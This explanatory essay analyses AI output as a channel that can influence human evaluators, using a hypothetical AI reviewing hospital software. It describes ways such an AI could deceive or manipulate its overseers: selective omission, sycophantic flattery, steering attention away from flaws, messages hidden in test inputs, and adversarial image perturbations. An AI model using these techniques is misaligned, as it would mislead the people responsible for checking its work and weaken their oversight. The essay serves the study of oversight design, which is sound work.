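# AI output as a communication channel to humans: bandwidth, expressivity and the risk of manipulation

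## What it means to treat AI output as a channel to its reader

An AI system can affect the world through the people who read its output, whether that output is a written answer, a flagged line of code or a number on a dashboard. Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, call this output a channel, a term borrowed from communications engineering. Here it means any route by which an AI's output reaches a person and can change what that person believes or does.

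The clearest case is an AI that can only put words on a screen, because it runs on a computer with no network connection, no machinery and no access to money. Suppose a technician reads in its output that a valve in the plant is about to fail, and replaces the valve. The system has changed something in the plant by changing what the technician believed. In Barstad's *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022), an essay written as a dialogue with an imaginary friend, the friend insists that any use of such a system lets it affect the world outside the computer, because communicating with people is a way of affecting it. Preventing this completely would mean letting nobody see the output, which would leave little reason to run the system.

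Better engineering could not remove this influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that almost any AI in contact with people will influence them, and that many systems are useful only because they do. Their example is a program that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn faster. The program would be worthless if it left the pupils' beliefs unchanged. They use this example to argue against treating all intentional influence by an AI as manipulation, and the objection seems good. If influence as such were the danger, no AI that people consulted would be safe, so the useful questions are which kinds of influence a given channel allows, and how much.

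### A piece of software awaiting release

Suppose a company has finished a new version of a program, about 10,000 lines long, that hospitals will install. Before the release, an engineer asks an AI whether the program is safe. She is an evaluator, a person whose job is to judge AI output and whose verdict decides what happens next, in this case whether the company releases the program.

Nobody knows what the AI's training has disposed it to do. It may report whatever it finds, or it may produce the kind of review that engineers tend to approve. In the worst case, it favours releasing a program with a security hole because the hole would later be useful to it. The engineer cannot find out which is true by asking the AI, since the reply would come through the same channel, but she can decide what form the answer may take.

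Two quantities describe that decision. Bandwidth is how much information the channel carries, in bits, where *b* bits can distinguish 2<sup>*b*</sup> messages. (Engineers often use the word for a rate, but the rate has a separate name, throughput, and can be measured in units as simple as words or claims per minute.) Expressivity is the range of things the permitted messages can convey, from a yes or no to free conversation. The two often grow together, but not always. A table of a thousand pass/fail test results carries up to a thousand bits but can convey only test results, whereas a twenty-word sentence carries fewer bits but can do other things, such as offer the engineer a bribe.

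The narrowest answer is a yes or a no, which is one bit. The engineer gets a verdict and nothing that would help her check it. She must either take it on trust or redo the whole review by hand, which raises the question of how useful the verdict is to her.

She might instead let the AI point at lines of code. Picking one line out of 10,000 takes a little over 13 bits, and the AI still cannot argue for anything. But it can influence which code she reads. If she spends the afternoon on line 4,012, she is not looking at line 9,300, and the lines she never reads are a bigger worry than the ones the AI marks. Barstad's imaginary friend compares pointing out bugs with the way magicians direct an audience's attention.

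A written report includes reasons, so the engineer can follow the argument, rerun the tests it cites and catch a mistake. But the report can also persuade her through things unrelated to the code, such as an authoritative tone. The written reasons could therefore help her catch a bad review or make her more likely to accept one.

Open conversation lets the engineer ask follow-up questions, which is how people usually find out what is true. It also lets the AI base each message on what she has just said, including which doubts she raised and which reassurances seemed to settle them. The conversation doesn't have to stay on software. In such a conversation, it is no longer obvious whether her questions or the AI's replies determine the direction of the review.

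### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and error

Suppose the engineer reads a report and approves the release. The report has persuaded her in the broad sense that it changed her beliefs or choices through communication, by fair means or unfair. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term about this broadly and treats manipulation as one part of persuasion. An AI can persuade people without anyone intending it to. Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion by its effect, which is that using the system changes what people believe, and deliberately leaves out intent. One of its cases is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer assigned in 2022 to check whether the company's conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He came to believe that the model was sentient, though Google had no wish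 for it to convince him of that.

Fair persuasion, which the literature mostly calls rational persuasion, supplies facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up under the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses instead of informing it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between offering reasons a person can consciously evaluate and exploiting vulnerabilities in how people judge. Agreeing on a definition does not settle which cases fit it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

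Philosophers have not produced a tidier definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most attempts into three families: manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, and as pressure short of coercion. A review of the hospital software could do any of these. It could state that the program passed 99% of its tests, where "failed one test in a hundred" would have made the engineer pause. It could give her a groundless suspicion about a harmless function. Or it could repeatedly mention that the launch is tonight and her colleagues are waiting.

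Those reminders are a problem for the popular view that manipulation has to be hidden. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is likely to be a prerequisite. They reason that a known influence is persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are usually not hidden, and most people would still call them manipulative. This objection is especially relevant to evaluators. An engineer may see what the reminders are doing and give in anyway, and a definition that covered only hidden influence would leave out every weakness that a warned reader can notice and still fail to resist.

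Deception is manipulation that works by causing a false belief. One way to deceive is to lie, which means asserting what one takes to be false, but it is awkward to speak of what a machine "takes to be false". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids this problem by defining deception only in terms of how the system operates. A system persuades when it operates as though the claim it promotes were true, and deceives when it does not. We can test this by changing the inputs and watching the behaviour. Suppose the AI reports that the program's login module is sound. The engineer then gives the same AI the same program and asks it to break in. If it goes straight for a flaw in the login module, the report looks deceptive. If it tries the login module and gets nowhere, a flaw that somebody discovers there later was probably an honest miss. An AI that recognises the test could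 deliberately fail to break in, so a failed attempt is weaker evidence of honesty than a successful one is of deception.

True statements can deceive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. The listener ends up with a distorted idea of the danger.

Manipulation is harder to distinguish from honest persuasion when the facts are true and the speaker sincerely believes the conclusion. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason for caution. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, so she withholds them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions: the speaker aims to persuade; she believes her thesis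 is true and justified; she knows of accurate information that the listener might count against it; she deliberately omits that information for fear it will mislead him; and he has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob, partly because her method would stop working if he understood it.

The software review can meet the same conditions, or come as close as a machine can. The report cites three hundred tests that the program passed and omits one crash. The AI acts throughout as though the crash were irrelevant, and it may be right. But it left the crash out because mentioning it would have made the engineer hold the release. That is manipulation on Breakey's account, and also on the definition above, since the AI used the report to steer her judgement rather than inform it.

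Small changes to the story would reverse the verdict. If she had asked for the strongest case in favour of release, she would know to expect one-sidedness. If the report had room for only a few points, the AI could fairly choose the most telling ones. Breakey accepts limited time and space as an excuse for omissions, but adds that it stops applying in long or repeated exchanges. This creates a problem for anyone who sets a tight length limit, because every report then has to leave things out, and a missing fact, taken alone, is no longer much evidence of anything.

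A real case on the border with accidental error is the update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and began withdrawing within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them on to impulsive acts, a tendency called sycophancy. Nobody at the company had intended this. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway,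 a decision it later described as wrong.

OpenAI certainly made a mistake, but it is harder to say whether the model's flattery was manipulation, because it wasn't a random error like misreading a date. Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward in training, and it has an intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. A model that gets higher ratings for agreeing with people has an incentive to flatter, whether or not anything inside it resembles a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to classify such a system. One can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keep it and deny that the system manipulates, say that the system manipulates in a looser sense, or blame designers who took too little care.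 *AI Deception* (2025) drops the requirement of intent for deception, which it defines only by whether the system's signals produce false beliefs and actions that benefit the system.

Defining manipulation without requiring intent is practical for judging a channel, because the engineer needs to know how the output affects her. Flattery that wins approval through a reader's liking for agreement exploits a weakness in judgement, so it counts as manipulation even if no one intended it. A wrong line number from a misread file is an error. Over many reviews, such errors should sometimes make the program look better than it is and sometimes worse, while a learned habit of pleasing the evaluator will keep skewing the reviews in the same direction.

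It is unclear how far human approval teaches such habits, and the GPT-4o episode alone could lead readers to overestimate the effect. An early analysis of Anthropic's preference data, described in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reanalysed three collections of such judgements, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree therefore exists but is uneven. An AI rewarded in training each time an engineer accepted its review could face similar pressure without anyone intending it, which is one reason "unknown motives" need not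 mean hostile ones.

It also helps to distinguish attempted manipulation from successful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues separate harm in the process, which is present whenever a system tries to bypass someone's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the person changes their mind and is worse off for it. They measured both in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. An evaluator who counts suspicious phrases in a report therefore learns something about the report, but less about how it has affected her.

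### Two disputes

The engineer's choice among the four forms of answer depends on two questions that people in the field dispute. One is whether narrowing the channel lowers the risk. Barstad holds that people can decide how much expressivity to allow and can gain some safety by allowing less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, has claimed that a sufficiently powerful system could use any channel of even medium bandwidth to build up to overpowering capabilities. A yes-or-no answer contains less that could mislead the engineer than a conversation does, but it also gives the engineer less to check.

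The other dispute is over whether a reader's care is enough to keep her from being misled. A careful evaluator has warning, training, a motive to get the answer right, and the time and tools to resist a misleading one. How much these help may depend on the AI producing the output. The extreme case is a superintelligence, which Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes as intelligence of far greater than human levels. Such an AI would be far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including understanding people. If the reviewer were a superintelligence, it is uncertain whether any amount of preparation would let the engineer tell a sound review from one that only looks sound to her.

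## Bandwidth: how many different messages can reach the reader

If the AI may answer only yes or no, the engineer can receive just two messages, and she can write down in advance what she would do on receiving each. Every extra bit doubles the number of messages, so with *b* bits her possible reactions form a table with 2<sup>*b*</sup> rows. Somebody could in principle check every row beforehand for a message that would make her do something she shouldn't, such as switching off the monitoring. If no row contains such a reaction, no AI can cause one, because it can only choose among the rows. The main attraction of a low-bandwidth channel is that this guarantee would hold even against an AI far more intelligent than its reader.

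It depends on some demanding conditions, though. The table describes one reader, one question and one state of mind. A "yes" might affect the engineer differently after a month of reliable answers, so somebody would have to redraw the table or add rows for each possible history. The count must also include everything about the answer that could affect her. If the AI can choose among eight recognisable delays before replying, the delay carries another three bits, and the yes-or-no channel has sixteen rows instead of two.

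Ten bits would let the AI pick one of 1,024 prewritten sentences. At a minute per sentence, one person could check them all in about 17 hours. If the AI can point to any line of a 10,000-line program, checking every possible message takes about four working weeks. At 20 bits there are about a million possible messages, and one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to check them. It is unclear how many possible messages are too many to be safe, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has guessed that 10<sup>8</sup> (27 bits) would probably be safe and 10<sup>30</sup> (100 bits) probably would not.

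### How many bits a written reply carries

Counting every possible string of characters gives a crude upper limit on the bits in a paragraph. With 26 letters and a space, each character could carry about 4.75 bits. A 50-word reply has about 300 characters, at six per word including the space, so it could carry about 1,426 bits. Real English carries far fewer, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish and a reader can often guess the next letter. For example, a reader who has seen "the engineer approved the rele" can guess that "ase" comes next.

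Claude Shannon measured this regularity in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a person guess each character of an unfamiliar text, trying again until the guess was right. When the person could see roughly 100 preceding characters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From the number of guesses each character took, Shannon calculated that the text's entropy is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, counting spaces as characters. Entropy is the average number of binary digits per character that the most efficient code would need.

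Later estimates have stayed fairly close to Shannon's. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists estimates from 1.25 bits per character, in a study that used gambling on the text, to 1.77, from a string-matching method. Language models now do nearly the same task as Shannon's guesser, since their basic training is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a model over 925 short stories and got 2.56 nats per token. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this comes to 3.7 bits per token, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character if a token is three to four characters long, as they assume.

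The entropy of English depends on the kind of text and how much of it the reader has already seen. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four models on web text. Their entropy estimates fell within Shannon's bounds when the models had seen 100 characters, and kept falling slowly out to about 10,000. A long report should therefore carry fewer bits per page than a short note, because its opening makes the rest easier to predict. Poetry had clearly higher entropy than web pages or Wikipedia.

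One bit per character is a reasonable round number for short replies. Assuming that rate and six characters per word, a 50-word reply carries about 300 bits and a 300-word reply about 1,800. Shannon's bounds give a range of 180 to 390 bits for the shorter reply and 1,080 to 2,340 for the longer one.

| Permitted answer | Bits | Rows in the table | Time to check at a minute per row |
|---|---|---|---|
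| Yes or no | 1 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| One of 1,024 prewritten sentences | 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| One line out of 10,000 | 13.3 | 10,000 | 4 working weeks |
| A 50-word reply | about 300 | about 10<sup>90</sup> | not feasible |
| A 300-word reply | about 1,800 | about 10<sup>542</sup> | not feasible |

The one-bit assumption describes text that people ordinarily write, but an AI with unknown motives could also send messages in bizarre sentences. There are roughly 2<sup>300</sup> normal-looking replies of 50 words, but if nothing filters out the strange ones, the number the AI could send is closer to 2<sup>1,426</sup>. A guarantee should use the larger number. The choice makes no practical difference for inspection, because even Shannon's lower bound leaves far too many rows to read. The check already takes years at twenty bits, which is about three words of English.

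### How fast people take in words

An AI can write much faster than anyone can read, so the reader's speed might be a useful limit on bandwidth. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combines 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. At the average speed, the engineer needs about 13 seconds to read a 50-word reply and 76 seconds to read a 300-word one.

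At one bit per character, she reads about 24 bits per second, enough to distinguish some 17 million messages. After about one second of reading, the table is therefore too large for anybody to inspect. Her speed does limit the total volume, to about 114,000 words in eight hours without a break. If an AI produces more than this, the surplus can influence her only indirectly, for example by making it harder to find what matters. Researchers have also slowed an AI to human speed to test a separate question, whether the extra speed helps it persuade.

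Speech is usually estimated to carry 39 bits per second. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 people reading the same 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages. They calculated information rates by multiplying syllables per second by the average information per syllable, which ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. Languages with less information per syllable tended to be spoken faster, so information rates varied less across languages than speaking speeds did.

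The estimate of 39 bits per second for speech by Coupé and colleagues does not mean that people take in more by listening than by reading. It accounts for how predictable a syllable is from the one before it in the same word, but not for what earlier words make predictable. Counted by words, the rate is much lower, at about 13 bits per second according to an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo cited in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025). Zheng and Meister also get 13 in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), assuming a comfortable narration speed of 160 words per minute, five characters per word and one bit per character. Most of the gap between 39 and 13 seems to come from how much redundancy each method removes.

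Zheng and Meister's better-known estimate is lower, at about 10 bits per second for typical human behaviour. In one of their examples, a skilled typist copies a manuscript at ten keystrokes a second, each carrying about one bit. In another, a competitor memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements and the competitor inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives nearly 12 bits per second. They estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits per second.

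The rate of 10 bits per second measures performance on a defined task, so it isn't a limit on how much an AI can influence someone. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the rate as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can eliminate per second. Somebody therefore has to define the task and decide which differences count. The measurement includes the typist's choice of key, for example, but not a yawn. Likewise, if the engineer's task is to find bugs, it would not include her growing fondness for the AI, although that might affect her next decision. Zheng and Meister consider the objection that people absorb much more unconsciously, and reply that the amounts may be small. By their calculation, a kitten that grows up surrounded by vertical stripes learns only about two bits about which orientations to expect. But the experience also changes some of the wiring in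 its visual cortex, so even if they are right about the quantity, a small number of bits can have a lasting effect.

All these figures are rough. Zheng and Meister think many of theirs are accurate to within a factor of two, and Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, estimate that the wider set, including the senses, is accurate to about an order of magnitude. Greater precision would not change much here, because even at 10 bits per second, an hour's work amounts to 36,000 bits, 20 times as much as the 300-word reply.

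### What one bit can decide

Suppose the engineer restricts the AI to answering "Is this program safe to release?" with yes or no. Her table then has two rows, one for releasing the program on "yes" and one for holding it back on "no". An inspector would find nothing wrong with either reaction, since both are what the company wants her to do. But if the AI answers "yes" when the program has a security hole, every hospital that installs the program gets the hole too.

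The inspection misses this because it covers only the reader. It can show that no permitted message would make her act recklessly or turn against her employer, but it can't show whether "yes" is true, because that depends on the program and her table contains nothing about it.

The number of bits in an answer can be a misleading guide to the harm it does. Suppose an AI approves every program it sees, and one program in twenty has a dangerous security hole. The AI's answer is perfectly predictable, so in Shannon's sense it carries zero bits of information. But an engineer who trusts the AI, and would otherwise hold back unapproved programs, will release them all, including the dangerous ones. The same AI makes no difference to an engineer who would have released everything anyway. The number of bits doesn't measure the harm because the harm depends on what the engineer would otherwise have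 done and on what is at stake.

The number of bits limits how precisely the AI can steer the outcome. For a given reader and question, an answer of *b* bits can bring about at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> different results. With one bit, the AI can cause a release or a delay, but it cannot get the engineer to send money to a particular bank account, because a twelve-digit account number alone takes about 40 bits. Narrow channels therefore hinder plans that need a person to carry out detailed instructions. They do much less to prevent a plan that needs only one wrong decision, and a company that asks an AI for a safety verdict has already made its decision depend on the answer.

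If her reactions to the remaining messages stay the same, removing messages cannot increase the most damage the AI can do, which is the damage in the worst row of the table. But her reactions may change. If the company replaces a written report with a bare verdict, she may respond differently to an unexplained "yes" than to a "yes" that comes with evidence. She could trust it less, which would be safer, or she could get into the habit of accepting it because there is nothing on the page to disagree with.

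### Many questions and many readers

Limiting each answer also does not limit the whole exchange, because bits add up across answers. Zheng and Meister note that in Twenty Questions, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from about a million. If the engineer asks an AI 300 yes-or-no questions, she receives as many bits as in a 50-word reply. Her questions still constrain what those bits can be about, but there are again far too many possible sequences of answers to inspect. Someone who relies on a low bit count should therefore set a limit for the whole project and count every question toward it.

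Even if each answer is very unlikely to lead to a serious mistake, the probability of at least one such mistake grows with the number of answers. If each answer independently leads to a serious mistake with probability *p*, the probability of at least one in *N* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If *p* is one in 10,000, the risk of at least one mistake is about 1% over 100 answers, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. Over 100,000 answers, a mistake is practically certain. While the risk is small, it is close to *N* times *p*, so halving *p* gains nothing if people then ask twice as many questions. This is a realistic worry with short answers, because they are quick to read and people may ask for more of them.

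Nobody knows *p* in advance, and a clean record is weaker evidence of a low *p* than it looks. Suppose 1,000 answers have caused no serious mistake. If *p* were 0.3%, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so the record does not firmly rule that value out. At 0.3%, the next 1,000 answers would have a 95% chance of causing at least one serious mistake. To be confident that the next 1,000 answers will cause none, people need a clean record many times longer than 1,000 answers. Even then, the calculation assumes that the AI will keep behaving as it did during that record.

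The assumption of independence is even more doubtful. Readers may be consulting copies of the same AI, with the same blind spots, and an argument that misleads one engineer will probably mislead others with similar training. Suppose that 10,000 engineers each ask one question, with *p* again at one in 10,000. The average number of mistakes is one, whether or not the mistakes are independent. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance that somebody makes one, but less than a 0.4% chance that five or more do. If instead the AI misleads either all of the engineers or none, the chance of any mistake is only one in 10,000, but when it happens, all 10,000 engineers are misled.

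Whether independent or shared mistakes are worse depends on the harm. If a single bad release would be catastrophic, independent mistakes are more dangerous because there are more chances for one to happen. If society can absorb a few bad releases but not thousands at once, shared mistakes are more dangerous. The formula gives the probability of at least one bad release, so by itself it can make a population of identical readers look misleadingly safe.

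Shared mistakes also make it less useful to ask more people. Suppose the company requires three engineers to approve each release, and each wrongly approves 1% of unsafe programs. If their errors are independent, all three will approve one unsafe program in a million. But if they all rely on the same AI's answer, and it misleads all three into approving one unsafe program in 200, unsafe programs will get through at least 5,000 times as often.

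## Expressivity: what the messages can convey

A thousand bits can encode about 200 chess moves, if a typical position offers 32 legal moves and each move therefore carries five bits. They can also encode about 170 words of advice, at one bit per character. The two channels have equal bandwidth, and both allow too many possible messages for anyone to inspect them all. But an AI that sends chess moves to someone playing a game can do little except help her win, make her lose or teach her bad habits. With 170 words, it could tell her that a colleague is lying to her, or ask her to copy a file.

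Low expressivity lets people rule out whole classes of messages without reading them. No sequence of chess moves can express an accusation against a colleague, so nobody has to search 2<sup>1000</sup> sequences for one. This guarantee is weaker than checking every sequence, because it depends on how the reader interprets the moves. If she knew a code that turned moves into letters, the same channel could carry an accusation.

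### From a yes or no to a conversation

The table lists common forms of output, roughly from the least expressive to the most, with the software review as the example.

| Form of output | What the engineer gains | What a misleading AI gains |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | A verdict | One wrong verdict |
| Multiple choice | Finer verdicts, within options she wrote | A choice of wrong verdicts |
| Highlighted code | Places to look | Influence over where she doesn't look |
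| Test inputs | Failures she can reproduce | Content hidden inside the inputs |
| Formal proof | A guarantee that a program can check | A true statement that she may misread |
| Free text | Reasons, and problems she never asked about | Arguments, framing, requests and offers |
| Images | Patterns that are hard to put into words | Effects on perception that involve no claim |
| Voice | Emphasis, and free hands | Tone, warmth and a pace that she can't skim |
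| Live conversation | Follow-up questions | Messages fitted to her replies |

How much a multiple-choice answer can convey depends on who writes the options. If the engineer writes them, they contain only what she has thought of, which restrains the AI but also stops it from reporting a problem that nobody foresaw. If the AI writes the options, it can put any message in them, so the channel is effectively free text.

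When an AI reports a bug by supplying a test input, the user can check the report herself. If the AI supplies a date of birth that crashes a hospital's program, she can run the program and watch it crash, whatever the AI's motives are. It is harder for her to check that a program has no bugs, because an AI that supplies no failing input may have found none or may be withholding one.

A formal proof is a chain of steps that a program can check. It may run to thousands of lines, far longer than a written report, but an engineer only has to read the statement being proved and the checker's verdict, so most of the bits never reach her. She can still misunderstand the statement, for example by taking a proof that medical software never crashes as a proof that it never displays the wrong dose.

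### Choosing how much the AI can express

In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, Barstad proposes that people deliberately choose a point on this scale. His extremes are an AI with internet access and a confined AI that only answers multiplication questions with yes or no. For code review, he suggests people might let the AI only mark areas that deserve another look or give examples of input that might cause unintended behaviour, and forbid it to write explanations. If they allow text, they can still limit what kind.

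Barstad's imaginary friend points out a gap in this, which is that an example input can itself be text. A hospital program has fields for names and notes, and an AI that may fill them in can use them to write the engineer a message. Barstad answers that he had noticed this gap and several others, but the friend worries more generally that people easily miss such gaps, often without knowing it. This one looks fixable. The company could feed the inputs straight to the program and show the engineer only which ones caused a crash, although she would then find it harder to work out why.

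The friend's other objection is that pointing at bugs already steers attention. This is harder to fix, because the engineer wants the AI to steer attention. Besides magicians, the friend mentions a selective attention test, in which people absorbed in one task overlook something in plain view. Barstad doesn't claim his methods are free of risk. He would have other AI systems, and people where possible, write the same pieces of code independently and compare the results. He would also record which changes came from the AI's suggestions, and what the finished system would have produced without them.

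That record would help with changes the AI suggested, but less with lines it never marked. The engineer could reduce that risk somewhat by spending part of each review on lines chosen at random, so that the AI doesn't influence which ones she reads. Comparing several systems helps less if they share blind spots. The friend also complains that a long list of partial safeguards doesn't show that the whole process is safe, and that extra complexity can make security worse. Barstad concedes these are good points.

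A person or a program must also check that the output keeps to the permitted form. A commenter on Barstad's essay points out that a person doing this has to read the output, and so is exposed to whatever it contains. If a program does it, the AI might exploit a flaw in the program. The commenter concludes that such limits make harm less likely but don't rule it out, and that combining several could be worthwhile. The problem seems much smaller for very narrow forms. A few lines of code can confirm that an answer is a whole number between 1 and 10,000, but deciding whether a paragraph is "purely factual" takes judgement, which an AI might mislead.

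### What the reader sends back

In a conversation, information also flows from the reader to the AI. This return channel matters even if it adds nothing to the AI's output.

Suppose there are eight kinds of engineer, and the AI may send one of eight sentences. Each kind would wrongly approve an unsafe program after reading a different one of the sentences, and would ignore the other seven. An AI that knows nothing about its reader gets the program approved one time in eight. If it first learns the answers to three well-chosen yes-or-no questions about her, it can identify her kind and succeed every time. Its output is three bits in both cases, and the table of her responses has the same bad row. The return channel therefore undermines any safety that rests on the AI not knowing which row is bad, but not a guarantee that rests on there being no bad rows.

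Personalisation supplies the same kind of information before the exchange begins, for example from a profile or earlier chats. A company that wanted to limit this information could start a fresh copy of the AI for every question. For a different purpose, Barstad similarly suggests that when people ask an AI for the same thing in two ways, the copy that gets one request shouldn't know about the other. But cutting the return channel also prevents the engineer from asking follow-up questions.

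Experiments suggest that conversation helps an AI persuade, though not always. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a static message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between one-shot and interactive formats. This is weaker evidence than the first paper's direct comparison, because the meta-analysis had only eight results for one format and four for the other, and they came from studies that differed in other ways.

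It is less clear that the advantage comes from learning about the reader. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rated their belief in a claim after every message from an AI persuader. Roughly half of the ratings barely moved, while the rest moved a lot early in the conversation and then drifted partway back. If the AI had been persuading people mainly by finding out what worked on them, the larger shifts should have come later. But most of these conversations had only four turns, which gave the AI little time to learn.

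Personal information also doesn't reliably make current systems more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), no assistant was more persuasive than a neutral one that used no personal context. Adding both context and a warm tone only brought an assistant back up to that level. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised letters about the climate on American parents and found more emotional engagement but no consistent change in behaviour. Mentioning someone's children is a crude use of personal information, so these results may be weak evidence about an AI that could work out which argument that person would find hardest to resist.

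Long acquaintance with a user is not enough to make a chatbot persuasive. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people were given a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot had far more opportunity to learn about its users, but the need to stay inconspicuous limited what it could say to them.

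### Pictures that shift what people see

Images could influence people without making any claim. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits to store, roughly 670 times as many as a 300-word reply carries. Most of those bits make no difference that a viewer would notice, so there is a lot of room for unnoticed changes.

Researchers first studied such changes as a weakness of machines. A neural network that classifies pictures can mistake a bear for a truck after changes to the pixels so small that people still see a bear. This kind of alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. To find one, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's answer and adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely.

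For some time it was in doubt whether the same alterations affect people at all. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found that people agreed only weakly with networks on adversarial images, and that this agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for superficial cues and the choice of possible answers.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) designed a more sensitive test in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. The researchers had altered one copy to make networks lean towards "cat", for example, and the other to make them lean towards "truck". The original photograph showed neither. People had to pick the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the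 more truck-like copy in others. Their answers for the same pair differed depending on the question, so they can't simply have been picking the copy that looked more distorted.

The effect was real but small. When no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people choosing between two near-identical pictures made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations did so 85.3% of the time. Larger changes, up to 16, influenced people more, but people asked to identify a single altered picture still made relatively few errors.

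Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a much larger effect in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They showed 119 people one picture at a time for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine animal categories it belonged to. They changed each picture by at most 30 units in total, on a scale where two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of that size hardly affects human judgement, and changes designed with a standard network hardly affected it either. But when they used a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When they aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

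"Small" means different things in the two studies. A 30-unit change in Gaziv and colleagues' study averages about 20 levels per pixel value (root mean square), which is more than Veerabadran and colleagues allowed for any pixel in their paired-image experiments. Gaziv and colleagues' viewers had no second copy to compare and saw each image only briefly, although varying the time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. Their result shows that a well-aimed change can have an enormous effect where a random change of the same size has almost none, but not that an invisible change can make people see a dog as a frog.

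Gaziv and colleagues used the network alone to produce and aim the alterations, without any data on how people responded. Their success depended on how closely the network resembled human vision, and the researchers expect better models to find more such alterations. This gives some support to the worry that an AI with a good enough model of people could find unexpected ways to influence them without practising on them first.

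But naming an animal is a very different task from approving a software release. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that a perturbation might make a photograph of a politician look more cat-like, and leave open whether one could make the politician look more trustworthy. They also warn that a weak effect on each person could add up across a population. In a software review, people can easily avoid most of this risk by having the AI supply the numbers and an ordinary charting program draw the picture, so that the AI never controls the pixels.

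### Text, voice and video

Richer sensory output may not give a persuader much more power, since video seems to persuade only slightly better than its own transcript. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in 7,609 Americans, using 48 political advertisements and 24 popular clips about Covid-19. People watched a clip, read its transcript or got nothing. Those who watched were modestly more likely than those who read the transcript to believe that the events had happened, but video's advantage in changing attitudes and behaviour was only a third as large.

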